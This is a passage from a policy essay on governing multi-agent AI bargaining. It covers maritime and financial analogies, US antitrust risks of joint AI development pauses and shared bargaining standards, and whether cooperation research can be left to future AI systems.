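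| Report | Reports of incidents before they turn into wider failures | Crash reports for self-driving cars |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and procurement standards | Product liability and car insurance |

Regulators could adapt several of these with little new science. An ID mostly requires agreeing on a format and making people use it. Evaluation and containment are harder, because firms can't test their programs against their rivals' programs, and no exchange can halt agents that trade privately.

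Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* draws on maritime governance instead. International law obliges states to cooperate at sea, and ships rely on shared ways of communicating and resolving conflicts. This seems a better model than finance for agents that meet without a common operator, though seafaring states took centuries to develop it.

Work like this is inexpensive, but nobody does much of it because competition authorities have no duty to explain their methods to AI developers, and academic economists get little credit for doing so. The joint call excludes purely policy-oriented work, which would probably rule out a memo of this kind. The memo's main weakness is that it offers five lists of good ideas without assigning anyone to act on them. The foundation seems to know this, since it planned a seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, on who should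 carry out each action.

### When competition law gets in the way

Other fields can also hinder alignment work. Competition law, for example, might discourage developers from adopting common bargaining standards for their agents. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* bases its argument for such standards on differences in how people bargain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Average offers from Western students were usually 42–48%, but those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Agents trained in different environments might differ in the same way.

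Developers could agree on the rewards and environments they use in training, on instructions for the people who rate an agent's bargaining, or on written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also build a single system together. Torges thinks an agreement on compatible systems would need little enforcement, because a developer that broke it would also suffer from the resulting clashes. But he leaves open what competition law would allow.

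The legal danger is clearest for a different agreement, a joint pause in AI development. In 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a US court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to limit output, which is normally illegal whatever the reason. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

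Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees little antitrust risk if each company decides on its own to pause, more if they all sign up with one auditor, and the most if they make binding commitments to one another. But a pause needs firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties to work, and each of these would help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests several remedies:

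- Congress could extend a law that gives joint research more lenient treatment in court and protects it from triple damages. The law currently excludes agreements that restrict output.
- Congress could copy a 2015 exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry on the subject.
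- Companies could ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out.

A law requiring developers to stop at a certain level of danger would be simpler still, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

Others think the danger is smaller than this suggests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the agencies' inquiry that cooperation on standards, safety tests and interoperability often helps competition, and PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) says much the same of safety initiatives. Felstead accepts that most safety collaborations might survive in court, but argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that companies may stay away even if their fears are unfounded. That is plausible, but a company that doesn't want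 to restrict its own agents could also use legal risk as an excuse.

The risk for a bargaining standard probably depends on what the standard covers. Suppose a part costs the seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer. A rule that agents always split the gain evenly sets the price at $80. If every seller's agent follows the rule, the buyer pays $80 even when several sellers compete for the order, and a competition authority would have good reason to object. A better rule would account for the buyer's alternatives. If another seller offers the part for $65, the gain from dealing with the first seller is only $5, and an even split gives a price of $62.50.

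A standard that only required agents to wait before locking in a demand, or to respond to threats in a certain way, would not fix prices or limit output, so it should be much safer legally than a pause. Developers could find out whether such a standard poses a legal problem from a careful legal opinion, which would cost far less than most research grants.

### Leaving the work to later AI

Perhaps nobody needs to do this work yet. AI is improving quickly, with the length of software tasks that models can complete doubling about every four months by 2024, according to figures Breeden cites. People with trustworthy AI assistants would be much better at designing cooperative systems than people are now, and very capable systems might work out how to cooperate without help. Funders might then do more good by spending money for bargaining research on making the first such assistants trustworthy.

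The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of this but gives five reasons to start now. Alignment may fail early, and the first aligned systems will need to bargain over their successors. Developers may go straight to very capable systems, because they can or because rivals pressure them to. Later systems may face such fast competition that they have little time to solve the problem. Finally, knowing which failures are unavoidable would help people decide what kind of AI future to aim for.

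These reasons vary in strength. An early failure of alignment would be a disaster, but it might also undo any training in how to bargain. The Center concedes that preventing conflict between misaligned systems could be harder than preventing misalignment. Developers now seem less likely to skip the intermediate systems, since language models improved in steps and already speed up AI research. Pressure from rivals hasn't eased, though. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads.

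The point about successors is the most persuasive, since today's developers could build in habits that later prevent a deal. Torges further supports it by arguing that two systems with different rules of fairness can't simply choose the better rule, because each rule favours one of them. They would have to bargain over the rule, which would require another rule. He doubts that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could have been sure of resolving the Cuban missile crisis.

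Today's developers may find it easier to agree on a rule than their future systems will, because they know less about which rule will favour them. Suppose one rule gives the first company's system 60 and the second's 40, another does the reverse, and both systems get nothing if they follow different rules. Systems that know which rule favours them will argue over which to use. Developers who don't know expect 50 from either rule, so they only care about choosing the same one. This advantage disappears as the companies learn which rule will favour their systems, and greater intelligence won't restore it.

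Still, Torges admits that capable systems might be reasonable enough to agree on a rule by discussing it. Language models learn from much the same text, which could give them similar ideas of fairness. There is also some evidence that AI can steady a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), simulated prices stayed closer to fair value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But the paper's larger warning is that better models can make the whole system riskier, and advanced models did not reliably prevent bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' market.

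The case for waiting is therefore good for some kinds of work and poor for others. Later AI systems will probably write better proofs about ideal bargaining programs at almost no cost, so a funder loses little by putting that work off. Companies already use pricing agents, and better AI in 2030 won't undo what customers overpay in 2027, although authorities can correct that sort of mistake as they go. They can't do that with an agent's irreversible commitments, so somebody has to decide what agents may bind themselves to before companies deploy agents that can do it. Later AI can help with that decision only if it is available before then.
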